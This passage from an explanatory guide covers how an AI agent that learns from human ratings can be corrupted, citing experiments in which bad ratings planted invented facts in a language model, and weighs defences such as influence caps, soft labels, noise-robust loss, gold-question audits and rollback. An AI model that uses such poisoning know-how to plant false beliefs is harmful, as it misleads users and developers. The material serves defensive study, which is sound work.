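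The effect was weaker when the model answered freely. The invented animal and the false news did not appear in its open answers at ordinary doses of bad ratings. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were bad, only 16% of its open answers contained false content. Training with DPO also reduced the effect, to 11% on multiple-choice questions. The main results come from a model with seven billion parameters, and large companies may filter ratings in ways the researchers couldn't test. Still, the results show that a developer shouldn't rely on dilution alone.

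### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest precaution is to hold back doubtful labels until someone has checked them, but this leaves the agent less to learn from. Kongsilp's most cautious reader of reactions mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8% in the previous version, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. After two weeks, four of its five runs were close to the best possible score and were learning from about two attempts a day. By day 60, the scores of those four runs had fallen from 53–60 to 9–22, although at least 90% of the lessons were correct. Kongsilp could not explain the decline.

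Holding back every disputed label also skews the data towards questions everyone agrees on, which are mostly the easy ones. Mistakes that everyone shares will still stay in the data.

The agent should also record who gave each answer so that it can handle corrections. Without this record, it can't tell 100 ratings by one person from one rating each by 100 people, or find the other labels that depended on Ben and Cal. But the agent then holds a file of its colleagues' mistakes, which a manager might want to use in a pay review. Colleagues who suspect this may stop answering. The designer can restrict access and delete old records, but deleting them early makes it harder to fix labels later.

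A limit on each person's influence should cap the number of ratings as well as the percentage. A rule that nobody may supply more than 1% of 10,000 ratings still allows each person 100, which was enough in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. A limit also reduces the influence of Ann, whose labels are the most accurate. It doesn't stop one person with several accounts, or several people with the same false belief.

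Soft labels limit the damage from each uncertain answer. If the votes leave a 70% chance that a room is free, the agent trains on "70% free" instead of "free". For a model that currently predicts 50%, the gap between prediction and label is then 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the model moves less towards "free". The agent also learns less from correct answers, and the method depends on accurate probabilities. After the ten grey entries, the agent would store "95% free", which is nearly as harmful as a firm label.

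Wang and colleagues instead change how the model learns from preferences. Let Δ be how much higher the model scores the preferred answer than the other one, and let η be the share of labels that the designer assumes are reversed. With a = η/(1 − η), the model minimises

−ln((e^Δ + a)/(e^Δ + 1))

Setting η = 0 gives the ordinary method, in which the labels that most contradict the model push it hardest. At Δ = −4, the push is 0.98 out of a possible 1. Setting η = 0.2 reduces it to 0.05, so a label that strongly contradicts what the model has already learned has little effect. With 40% of labels reversed, this raised the Llama model's result on dialogue from 69.8% to 85.6%. The guarantee requires the right answer to outnumber the wrong one on every kind of question. That isn't true of the grey entries, where Ann's answers would have little effect on the model.

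Automatic correction has the same weakness, because it sides with the majority. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a scoring model on all the human preferences in two datasets, then reversed the labels that conflicted with the model's scores, which were 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in the other. Language models trained on the relabeled datasets improved more than those trained on the originals, so the method probably fixed more mistakes than it made.

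Audits by subject are the best protection against shared errors, because they check people's answers against known facts. If three people are each right 90% of the time on a subject, and their errors are independent, their majority answer will almost never be wrong on two of five gold questions (questions with known answers). Two wrong answers are therefore a good reason to stop storing labels on that subject. Asking three colleagues five questions on each of six subjects takes 90 interruptions, so the agent should start with the subjects where a mistake would do the most harm. People may also recognise test questions and try harder on them.

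An audit finds errors only on subjects that the designer thought to test. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method for estimating how much each piece of feedback affected a trained model's performance. The method detected complex biases among the people who gave the feedback. A designer who notices that the model treats grey entries as free could use it to find the labels responsible.

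### Undoing a label

Deleting a wrong label from the agent's records doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The most reliable repair is to restore a copy of the model saved before the label arrived, then retrain it on all the later data except the wrong labels. This requires keeping old copies of the model and the complete training data. Training the current model on the corrected label is quicker, but the model may keep some of what it learned from the wrong one.

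Kongsilp's design makes the first kind of repair fairly easy. The main model never changes, and everything the agent learns goes into a small add-on that trains in a few minutes a night. A designer could restore an earlier add-on and repeat the later nights without the bad lessons. The agent also has to remove those lessons from any store of old examples it rehearses. One of Kongsilp's runs stayed at zero for 60 days because it kept replaying the failures that had caused its collapse.

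As after any correction, the agent should also recalculate the trust scores and the other labels that relied on them.

### Signs of trouble

General tests are a weak alarm. The models in Hillel and colleagues' main experiments kept about the same score on a broad test of knowledge while adopting false claims. The agent should look for more specific signs:

| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
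|---|---|---|
| People agree more often, but gold scores don't rise | A shared false belief, or a shared source | Ask how each person knows |
| A reliable person's score drops on one subject | That person is right and the majority is wrong | Ask gold questions on that subject |
| Several people give the same wrong gold answer | Copying or collusion | Count them as one source |
| One person or a new group suddenly supplies many labels | Poisoning, or a keen new colleague | Hold the labels back and check a sample |
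| Users thank the agent more, but its results don't improve | Politeness, or users who can't see the outcome | Look at what actually happened |
| The agent improves on one subject and gets worse on others | Too many lessons on the first subject | Balance the training examples |

Training an agent only on correct answers can still make it worse at tasks those answers don't cover. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, the larger model learned only from verified successes, about three quarters of which involved airline bookings. Its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on phone support, which it was not trained on. The test was small, with three runs and 40 phone tasks, but the smaller model also got worse at phone support in all three of its runs.

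When one of these signs appears, the agent should stop training before it investigates. It can keep answering questions with the last version that passed its gold questions. A delay of a few days does little harm compared with another week of learning from Ben and Cal.
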